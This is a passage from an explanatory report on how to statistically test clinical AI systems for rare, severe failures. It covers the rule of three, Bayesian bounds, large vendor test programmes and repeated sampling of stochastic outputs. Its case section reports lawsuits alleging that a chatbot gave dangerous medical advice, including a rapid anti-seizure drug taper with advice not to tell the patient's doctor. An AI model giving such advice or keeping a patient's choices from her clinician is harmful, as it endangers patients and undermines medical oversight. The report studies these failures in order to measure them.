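# Testing clinical AI for rare, severe harm when outputs vary and the model is opaque

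## What is a rare, severe failure of a clinical AI system?

A clinical AI system is software that uses a trained model to advise, triage, document or act in patient care. Some read scans and move suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list. Others turn a recorded consultation into a note, propose a diagnosis or dose to a doctor, or sort callers by urgency. General chatbots also count when people consult them about their health. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million users a day asked ChatGPT healthcare questions, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026).

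A rare, severe failure of a clinical AI system is an answer that causes death or permanent injury and occurs only once in many thousands of uses. A system can pass thousands of tests and still fail in this way. These failures are hard to measure partly because they are rare. It is also hard because the same question can produce different answers on different occasions, nobody can fully explain why a given model answers as it does, and the people and programs that grade test answers make mistakes.

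Answers vary most in systems built on a large language model (LLM), which produces text piece by piece. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a primer for clinicians in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, describes this process as predicting probable sequences. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. The software then usually draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how widely it samples among the candidates. Suppose the text so far is "You can stop the tablets", and the model assigns most of the probability to "only" (as in "only with your doctor's agreement") and 1 in 10,000 to "today". About once in 10,000 draws, the software will pick "today", and because each later piece depends on the earlier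 ones, the rest of the answer may well build on that error. Such output is stochastic, meaning that it can differ between runs on identical input.

A tester usually cannot tell why the model gave "today" any probability at all. The model consists of numerical weights, billions in the larger systems, which training has adjusted little by little. Many companies keep the weights and the design secret, so outsiders see only questions and answers. Even when the weights are public, researchers cannot yet reliably determine from them why a model produced a given answer. A model is opaque if either problem applies.

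### Which harms count as severe

The World Health Organization's patient safety classification grades the harm from an incident in five degrees: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Harm is mild when symptoms are slight or short-lived and need little or no treatment. It is moderate when the patient needs an intervention, such as another operation or course of treatment, stays longer in hospital, or has some lasting loss of function. It is severe when the patient needs life-saving or major intervention, loses life expectancy, or has major permanent or long-term damage. The grade is death when the incident, on the balance of probabilities, caused the patient's death or brought it forward in the short term.

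In this report, severe harm means death, permanent injury, or harm that needs life-saving or major intervention. This roughly matches the top two WHO degrees of harm, but WHO classes lesser permanent injuries as moderate.

An answer can do harm by what it recommends or by what it leaves out. Advising someone with epilepsy to stop an anti-seizure drug overnight is an error of commission. Suggesting breathing exercises for sudden chest pain and breathlessness, without mentioning emergency care, is an error of omission. Omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence in the answer may be true. *IatroBench* (2026), a test that scores the two separately, found more harm from omission than from commission on average in all six models it covered. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a "do nothing" comparator in its test of medical recommendations, which measures the harm of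 inaction and prevents a system from earning a perfect score by staying silent.

### From an answer to an injury

A clinical AI system can give a dangerous answer without hurting anyone. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes the steps that lead to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and harm is the resulting injury or damage. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a risk estimate has to account for every step from hazard to harm.

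*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After reading in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape. He spent three weeks in hospital, partly under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

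The hazard was an answer that offered bromide as a substitute for chloride without warning against eating it. The physicians think the answer probably concerned another use, such as cleaning, and it might have been harmless to a reader with a cleaning problem. The hazardous situation arose when a man relied on the answer to plan his diet, and the harm was his poisoning. Its severity is a matter of judgement. He recovered, but three weeks in hospital and treatment for psychosis could fit either "moderate" or "severe" in WHO's wording.

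The physicians never saw the man's chat log. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. This makes his account plausible but doesn't establish what he read, because another run, after a different conversation, may have produced something else. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none of them made the bromide mistake. That is encouraging about newer models, but a check this small would almost certainly miss a mistake that occurs once in several thousand answers.

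Two lawsuits from 2026 describe graver outcomes, though no court has ruled on the claims in either. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July. He alleges that GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT, recommended that he limit his movement and stay at home when he had recurrent dizzy spells, and described tenderness in his groin as probably not dangerous. A day later he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which nearly killed him. Doctors attributed the clot to his lack of movement, according to the suit. Winters also claims that early replies told him to consult a medical professional and that later ones dropped the advice, ARY News reports. OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care.

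EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports a lawsuit filed in October by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle. They allege that in January GPT-4o produced a plan for reducing their daughter's dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used an older version that is no longer available.

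The Wan case shows how hard it can be to recognise the hazard in an answer. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman's family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports that her parents call the taper rapid. The drug's US label recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and the plan lasted 25 days. A grader who compared only the length of the plan with the label might have passed it. If the allegations are right, much of the danger lay in Wan's circumstances. Dupré's *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (2026) reports that she had at one stage had seizures almost daily and was coming off her medicine without her doctor's knowledge. Her epilepsy also makes it harder to establish whether the taper caused her death, because people with epilepsy can die in this way without any change of dose.

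Cases like these show that harm can occur, or in the lawsuits that it may have occurred, but not how often. Nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about replacing chloride or stopping lamotrigine and received a safe answer, received a bad answer and ignored it, or came to harm that no doctor connected with a chatbot. The bromide case reached a journal because the poisoning was unusual and a hospital worked out the cause. A heart attack after a falsely reassuring answer would be harder to trace to a chatbot because it would look like any other heart attack.

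### How rare is rare?

In the European scheme for drug labels, a rare side effect affects up to 1 in 1,000 people, according to Vanderbilt Health. A very rare one affects up to 1 in 10,000, an uncommon one up to 1 in 100, a common one up to 1 in 10, and a very common one more than that. Everyday usage is much looser. Jackson and Ancker, two researchers at Vanderbilt, put patients' questions to four chatbots of the GPT-4o generation. In the answers that gave a figure for "rare", it meant up to 4% of people on average, forty times the European limit.

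The European words count people who take a drug. With a clinical AI system one could count answers, conversations or patients, and the choice makes an enormous difference. A failure rate is the probability of a defined severe failure per stated unit, and without the unit the number means nothing. Take a made-up system that fails severely in 1 of every 100,000 answers. If failures strike independently, the chance of at least one in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which gives the following:

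| Unit | Answers in it | Chance of at least one severe failure | European word for that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | very rare |
| One conversation | 20 | about 1 in 5,000 | rare |
| One patient, over a year of moderate use | 200 | about 1 in 500 | uncommon |
| One patient, over a year of very heavy use | 39,000 | about 1 in 3 | very common |

The last row is more realistic than it looks. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), which republished a New York Times investigation. If half of those were the chatbot's replies, she received about 39,000 in the year. Most will have had nothing to do with medicine, so the row is an upper extreme, not an estimate of her risk. The table also assumes that bad answers occur independently,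 which is doubtful. An LLM builds each reply on the conversation so far, and a conversation that has gone wrong may stay wrong for weeks, as both lawsuits allege. Fewer patients would then receive bad answers than the table implies, but each of them would receive more.

A failure rate also has to be stated for a population of use, which is the mix of inputs a system receives in service. Suppose the made-up system is flawless except on questions about stopping anti-seizure drugs, where 1 answer in 10 is dangerous, and such questions make up 1 in 10,000 of its inputs. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. In an epilepsy clinic where half the questions are of this kind, the same system would have a failure rate of 1 in 20. A test set without any such questions would show no failures, and one made up entirely of them would show a failure rate of 10%. Both figures are correct for their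 own mix of questions, but neither is the rate the clinic should expect. The language of the inputs matters too. Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, so an English test of any size would have left out the conditions in which she used it.

Even a very low rate of severe failure per answer produces many failures when a chatbot is widely used. If a system gives ten million answers a day and 1 in 100,000 is a severe failure, it produces 100 severe failures a day, or 36,500 a year. At the same hypothetical rate, ChatGPT would produce at least 400 a day, since 40 million people ask it about health each day and each gets at least one answer. Not all of these failures would injure someone, because people sometimes disregard or check the answers. But hardly anyone using the system would notice a problem. A doctor who reads 50 of its answers on each of 250 working days a year would see one such failure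 every eight years, on average, and might well dismiss it as a one-off.

Severe errors are not always rare, and common ones are easier to test for. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Wu and colleagues in which up to 24.6% of cases drew recommendations with the potential for severe harm. At that rate, about 25 of the first hundred cases contain such an error, so a tester can count the errors, compare products, and check whether a repair has worked. A system that fails in 1 of 100,000 answers has only about a 1 in 90 chance of producing even one failure in a single pass through that test's 1,100 items. A tester should therefore expect a clean result from such a system, just as from one that never fails.

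## How many failure-free tests show that a failure is rare?

A system that fails once in 100,000 answers will usually pass 1,100 test items without a failure, but such a result is evidence against much higher failure rates. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a tester would expect 11 failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 63,000. The highest failure rate that the tester still has to take seriously lies between those two rates.

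To find it, let *p* be the probability of a severe failure in one test and *n* the number of tests. The system passes one test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a tester rules out any rate that would make the clean result less than 5% likely, so the borderline rate satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

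Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate that the test data do not exclude at 95% confidence. For 1,100 items with no failures, the bound is 3/1,100, or about 1 in 370. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Surgeons needed this rule in the 1990s, when they were taking up keyhole operations and publishing series of patients without a single death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication absent from a series of *n* patients can still happen to a later patient, and that its risk could be as high as 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can only rule out a complication rate above about 3%, which would still be a high rate for an injury as serious as a severed bile duct.

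If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. This is the rate *p* at which *n* tests would have a 5% chance of producing at most one failure, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05. With two failures, the bound is about 6.3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
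| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4,740,000 |

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Suppose a company plans 30,000 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 47,400 to try to pass under the looser rule. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 uses would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Adding more stages would raise that chance further.

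### What a trial of this size can miss, and whom it can punish

Small trials usually miss rare failures. If a system fails in 1 of every 10,000 answers, 1,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of showing at least one failure, since 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. The developer would truthfully report a perfect score more than 90% of the time. With 10,000 tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises to 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000 tests.

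The trial can also reject a system that is safe enough. Suppose a regulator wants a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and accepts only systems that complete 30,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails once in 100,000 answers is ten times safer than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the trial and being rejected. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000, which is 58 times lower than the regulator's limit.

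A zero-failure rule needs the fewest tests to establish a given bound, but allowing one failure is fairer to safe systems. If the regulator runs 47,400 tests and tolerates a single failure, a system ten times safer than the target is rejected only about 8% of the time. This does not make it easier for unsafe systems to pass, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 still has a 5% chance of passing. A zero-failure rule also gives a developer a strong motive to argue that a single failure was not really severe.

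### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the population of use, that the system stays fixed, and that grading is free of mistakes. Real test programmes depart from all of these assumptions to some degree.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a team writes 300 patient stories and rewords each one 100 times, which makes 30,000 tests. If the system handles every wording of a story in the same way, the team has effectively run only 300 tests, and its bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Repeating identical questions creates a similar problem. In real systems, results for the same story are usually partly correlated, and the tester has to measure how strongly.

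A mismatch between the test inputs and the population of use can be worse, because it doesn't show in the results. The made-up system, for example, fails only on questions about stopping anti-seizure drugs. A random sample of 30,000 inputs would contain about three such questions, so the system would pass a zero-failure trial 74% of the time. An epilepsy clinic that relied on the bound of 1 in 10,000 would then have a failure rate of 1 in 20.

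The bound also holds only if the system stays the same, since a new model, a rewritten instruction or a different safety filter may add failures that the old tests could not have caught. If the grader misses half of severe failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### The limits of testing alone

Aircraft engineers faced this testing problem decades ago. A common requirement for the most critical flight systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

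In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a requirement of this kind by running the software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years. A good estimate of the failure rate requires more than one failure, so an adequate trial would take even longer.

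Reaching a very low failure rate could take impractically long even if engineers fix faults as they find them and can perhaps extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on 0.08% after they removed its sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aviation requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure. For five other programs, the estimates were between 40,000 and 680,000 years.

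Redundancy doesn't solve this problem either. If a main program fails on one input in 1,000 and a separate checker misses one failure in 1,000, the pair fails on one input in a million, provided the two fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why programs tend not to fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely than average to defeat another, even when separate teams wrote them. Experiments with duplicated programs found an improvement, but a much smaller one than independence would predict. To measure the improvement in a particular case, a tester would have to observe joint failures, which are too rare to observe.

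Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems, which bears on how much of this carries over to medicine. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, so an hour of flying takes an hour to test. But if a system receives only one input a day, a tester can run through years of its working life quickly. They calculated that checking such a system to the same level of reliability would take about 16 months at a tenth of a second per test.

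A clinical chatbot looks more like the slow system. One patient may send it a few messages a week, but a data centre can generate thousands of answers at once, so producing three million answers is fairly easy. Somebody then has to decide which are dangerous. Butler and Finelli noted that judging an output often takes longer than producing it, as it does in medicine. If a physician needs five minutes per answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, or a little over one working year. Three million take about 125 working years, which is expensive but not absurd for a large company.

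Testing becomes impractical again when a system is very widely used. ChatGPT has 40 million health users a day, so showing that it has less than one severe failure a day would take about 120 million failure-free tests, or 5,000 years of one physician's work. Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore applies to the most widely used clinical AI systems, but not to all of them.

Littlewood and Strigini express this as a prediction, which may be easier to grasp than a bound. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing. By their analysis, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at one half, and the chance of another 10,000 at 1 in 11.

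The same formula applies approximately to counts of answers. After a trial of 30,000 failure-free answers, the odds are even that the next 30,000 will also be failure-free. A service that gives ten million answers a day gives 30,000 in about four minutes, and its chance of a full day without a failure would be 0.3%.

### Starting from what is already known

Hardly anyone starts with no opinion about the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their ignorant observer is unrealistic, and a developer would say that years of careful work should count as evidence. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor can include this evidence in a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates before testing. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results.

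Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much difference this can make. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues visible on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors have given a new agent to 167 patients, and none has had a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. Winkler and colleagues instead start by guessing that the new agent is about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, they are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, and they estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022%.

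That is a strong conclusion to draw from 167 patients, and most of it comes from the prior. Winkler and colleagues describe their prior as equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. It is stronger than that description suggests, because a distribution of that shape puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million before any patient has received the agent. A doctor who thought the new agent was probably much like the old one might well reject that implication if somebody pointed it out.

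Priors meant to express ignorance don't settle what the bound should be. The choice among them usually makes little difference, because the data soon outweigh it, but it makes a large difference when there are no failures. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, almost exactly reproduces the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives a bound of about 1.1% for the contrast agent instead of 1.8%. Others in the same family give bounds as close to zero as one likes. All of them also give a 50% chance, before testing, that more than half of patients will react, which no doctor believes.

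Winkler and colleagues also object to treating the upper bound as the cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead updated a prior informed by medical experts with the 13,000 negatives and used the average of the resulting distribution, which gave 5.3%. The upper bound, though meant to be cautious, had made the danger look smaller. Something similar could happen if a hospital compared a new AI system's upper bound with the measured error rate of its current practice. The new system would look worse whenever its trial was small, even if it was much safer, and patients would continue to suffer the old practice's errors.

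So there is a case for using priors, but developers have an obvious temptation to choose one that makes their system look safer. Littlewood and several colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which tries to limit this bias. The assessor supplies only a claim that he or she can defend, not a whole prior distribution, and the calculation then uses the worst distribution that fits the claim.

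Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, from evidence other than the tests, that a system's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at 1 in 100,000, and the other 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system has the best chance of slipping through. After *n* clean tests, the confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 is

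0.9 × (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% at about 8,300 tests, a little over a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, reaching 95% takes about 32,700 tests, which is no improvement on the rule of three.

The argument therefore depends on justifying the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini consider using a developer's record with similar products. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes. Each success would have to be a system whose failure rate was below 1 in 100,000, and showing that by testing takes about 300,000 failure-free tests per system. The new product would also have to resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter, and nobody had a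 good measure of resemblance for software.

They also show that to believe a system will probably run for a million hours without failing, after watching it run for a thousand, an observer must have given it almost a 50% chance of doing so beforehand. The thousand hours add almost nothing to that confidence. I think the right way to read most Bayesian safety arguments is to check how much of the final confidence was there before the tests began. The prior may still be justified, but then the evidence for it deserves more scrutiny than the number of tests. Both Bayesian methods also keep the other assumptions of the rule of three, including a representative sample and a fixed system.

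### Hippocratic AI's 307,000 test calls

The largest published test programme for a clinical AI system comes close to the numbers in the table above. Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that phone patients about appointments, medicines and follow-up care. Its system, Polaris, combines a main LLM with more than thirty others that check its work. The company hired thousands of nurses and doctors to hold simulated calls with the agent and flag unsafe advice. The company's own nurses reviewed the flagged calls, and physicians ruled on the difficult ones.

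The company's 2025 preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, reports more than 307,000 such calls by 6,234 clinicians. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in an early prototype to 96.79% in Polaris 1.0, 98.75% in Polaris 2.0 and 99.38% in Polaris 3.0. The share of advice that could cause severe harm was 0.06% in Polaris 1.0, 0.10% in Polaris 2.0 and 0.00% in Polaris 3.0.

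The 307,000 calls cover four versions of the system, and two of them gave severely harmful advice. The pooled record therefore isn't failure-free, so dividing 3 by 307,000 doesn't show that severe failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls. Even if there had been no failures, most of the calls tested software that the company had since replaced, so the result would describe an average over four versions rather than the one patients use now. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

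The relevant number is how many calls tested the final version, which can be estimated. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's own researchers, describes what appears to be the same programme, with slightly different figures. It gives the final version's rate of correct advice as 99.58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.53% to 99.63%. An interval of that width implies a sample of about 64,000 calls, or between 53,000 and 79,000 allowing for rounding.

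If none of 64,000 calls contained severely harmful advice, the upper bound is about 0.005%, or 1 in 21,000, which is roughly five times the pooled figure. Another reason to be careful with "0.00%" is that any rate below 0.005% rounds to it. Three severe failures in 64,000 calls would be reported as 0.00%, and the bound would then be about 1 in 8,000. Mukherjee and colleagues write that later versions eliminated these errors, which suggests a true count of zero, but a count would be clearer than a percentage.

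Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now reports more than 200 million patient interactions. At 0.005%, that many interactions would include 10,000 instances of severely harmful advice. This is the upper limit consistent with the test data, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. It also assumes that an "interaction" is equivalent to a test call, which is doubtful. Mukherjee and colleagues count more than 115 million interactions but only "more than 10 million real patient calls". If that ratio still holds, 200 million interactions are about 17 million calls, and the upper limit drops to about 900 instances.

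Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* presents the newest version alongside a company total of more than 725,000 test calls by over 7,500 clinicians. The total was about 500,000 in April 2026, when Polaris 4.0 was the current system. So even if all of the roughly 225,000 calls since then tested Polaris 5.0, and none went badly wrong, the bound for Polaris 5.0 would be about 1 in 75,000. For Polaris 4.0, the company reports 99.90% correct advice, 0.10% harmless errors, and 0.00% for everything worse. The same table gives human clinicians 0.00% for severe harm and death. That doesn't show that nurses never give dangerous advice, and the software's zeros don't show that it never does either.

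Hippocratic AI still has a reasonable case for its method. It argues that most developers test medical AI on a few hundred benchmark questions, or vouch for the quality of their training data, and that neither shows what a system will tell a patient. The arithmetic supports the first point. A perfect score on 300 questions is consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100, while 64,000 calls without a severe failure lower that upper limit by a factor of more than 200. The programme was also evidently able to detect severe failures. At Polaris 2.0's rate of 0.10%, 64,000 calls would have turned up about 64 of them, so the fall to 0.00% is far too large to be luck.

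The company also limits what its agents do. They don't diagnose or prescribe, they don't handle hospice care, mental health disorders or children under two, and they pass worrying calls to a human nurse. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's advice to design the system around the software so that it doesn't need the software to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time likewise never let an assessor assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. The many checking models should help too, though they may well make errors together on the hardest calls.

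It is uncertain whether simulated calls resemble real ones. About 96% of the original testers were nurses, and they averaged 49 calls each, so one tester's calls may have been much alike. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that live calls, with poor audio, indirect answers and sudden changes of language, reveal failures that curated data miss. The mix of cases also matters a lot. They report that Polaris 4.0 made escalation errors 0.07% of the time on live calls. On the company's benchmark of urgent symptoms, the same version scored 95.56%, an error rate of more than 4%. The two measures may define an error differently, but a sixtyfold gap is about what one would expect when one sample consists mostly of routine calls and the other of emergencies.

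Hippocratic AI's *A Multi-step Process to Ensure Safety* claims that the company's live record matches its simulated testing. A live record could be the strongest evidence of all. Ten million live calls without a severe failure would give an upper bound of about 1 in 3 million on the failure rate, for the mix of patients the company serves. But all the calls would have to be to one version, and somebody would have to notice any failures. The company uses automated raters to score every call, so the bound would depend on how reliably they recognise dangerous advice.

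### One hundred patients in a Boston clinic

At the opposite end of the scale, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE, an LLM system that takes a patient's history and suggests possible diagnoses. A hundred adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary care practice chatted with it up to five days before seeing their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice might do harm, or if the patient asked, but no physician had to do so.

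The researchers conclude that the system is feasible and "conversationally safe" under this kind of supervision. By the rule of three, the rate of conversations needing a stop could still be as high as 3%, or 1 in 33. At that rate, there would have been about 44 stops if all 1,452 urgent-care visits booked at the clinic during the study had begun with AMIE. The 3% bound also combines two versions of the system, because the team switched to a faster underlying model halfway through the study to reduce delays. Each version had only about 50 conversations, and 50 conversations without a stop give a bound of about 6%.

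The rate of severe failures was presumably lower than the rate of stops, because the criteria for stopping were broad and most advice worth interrupting would not have killed or maimed anyone. However, the supervisors also spoke up three times without stopping the chat. One asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone whom the clinic's staff had already judged to need emergency care, so it provides no bound on the rate of severe failures for some of the people most likely to come to serious harm.

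The clinic study's bound on rare failures is about 600 times looser than Hippocratic AI's. Its advantage is that the patients were real, with symptoms they hadn't rehearsed, and that a physician saw every word. Closely watching 100 patients is a sensible start for finding out whether people will use such a system and whether it often makes dangerous mistakes, and Brodeur and colleagues call for larger trials. But lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without a failure. The clinic would need more than a decade to see that many at the rate it booked urgent visits during the study, even if every patient agreed to take part and Google didn't change the model in that time.

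## What changes when the same question can get different answers?

A tester learns less than it may seem from one safe answer to a dangerous question, because the LLM can answer unsafely on the next run. The calculations so far used one failure rate for the whole system. When outputs vary between runs, it helps to give each prompt (the text a user or tester sends to the model) its own failure probability, *p*ᵢ for prompt *i*. The system's overall failure rate, *p*, is then the average of the *p*ᵢ over the population of use.

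Suppose a prompt about stopping an anti-seizure drug gets a dangerous answer 1% of the time. If testers run it once, there is a 99% chance they won't see the problem. If they run it 100 times independently, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An overall failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails in 1% of its runs (all the variation is within prompts) or that 1 prompt in 100 fails every time and the others never fail (all the variation is between prompts). Running each prompt once can't distinguish these two cases. If failures are spread evenly, a user who asks again will usually get a safe answer. If they are concentrated in a few prompts, asking again will produce another failure, but the developer has a specific fault to find and fix.

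### How much a repeated question is worth

If each answer scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of a single score is *p*(1 − *p*). This is the sum of the variance between the prompts' failure rates *p*ᵢ and the average variance within a prompt. The share that lies between prompts, *r*, is also the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. When failures are rare, *r* is roughly the chance that a prompt that has failed once will fail on a rerun.

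A tester who runs *n* prompts *m* times each averages the within-prompt part over *nm* answers, but the between-prompt part over only *n* prompts. The variance of the estimated failure rate is therefore

*r* *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*) *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nm*) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nm*)] × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

With *N* independent tests, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

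*N* = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If a team runs 100 prompts 100 times each and *r* is 0.5, its 10,000 answers give as much information as 10,000/50.5, or about 198, independent tests. More repeats per prompt would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed *n*/*r*, which is 200 here.

| Runs of each of 100 prompts | Answers to grade | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 | Worth if *r* = 0.9 |
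|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 182 | 110 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 917 | 198 | 111 |

If none of the 10,000 answers fails, the rule of three should use 198 instead of 10,000, which raises the upper bound from 0.03% to about 1.5%. The true bound may be lower, depending on how the failures are spread over prompts. But a trial without failures gives no information about *r*, because it doesn't show whether a prompt that fails once will fail again. Without other evidence, the safe assumption is *r* = 1, which makes the 10,000 answers equivalent to only 100 tests.

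For a fixed number of answers, new prompts always estimate the overall rate at least as well as repeats. Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive. Minimising the variance for a given budget leads to

*m* = √[(cost of a new prompt ÷ cost of another run) × (1 − *r*)/*r*].

If a physician needs an hour to write a case and five minutes to grade an answer, writing takes 12 times as long as grading. With *r* = 0.5, the best number of runs per prompt is then three or four. If automatic grading cut the time per run to a thousandth of the time needed to write a case, the best number would be about 32. Repeated runs are also the right choice when one prompt matters in itself, such as a question about chest pain that thousands of patients send in nearly the same words.

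### Finding prompts that fail now and then

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) found that running each prompt more times barely changed the overall failure rate but revealed many more prompts that could fail. They tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a general safety benchmark, so most failures were unsafe compliance with a request rather than bad medical advice. They ran each prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate experiment. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. Gemma's rate stayed at 0.63% while its count rose from 84 to 290.

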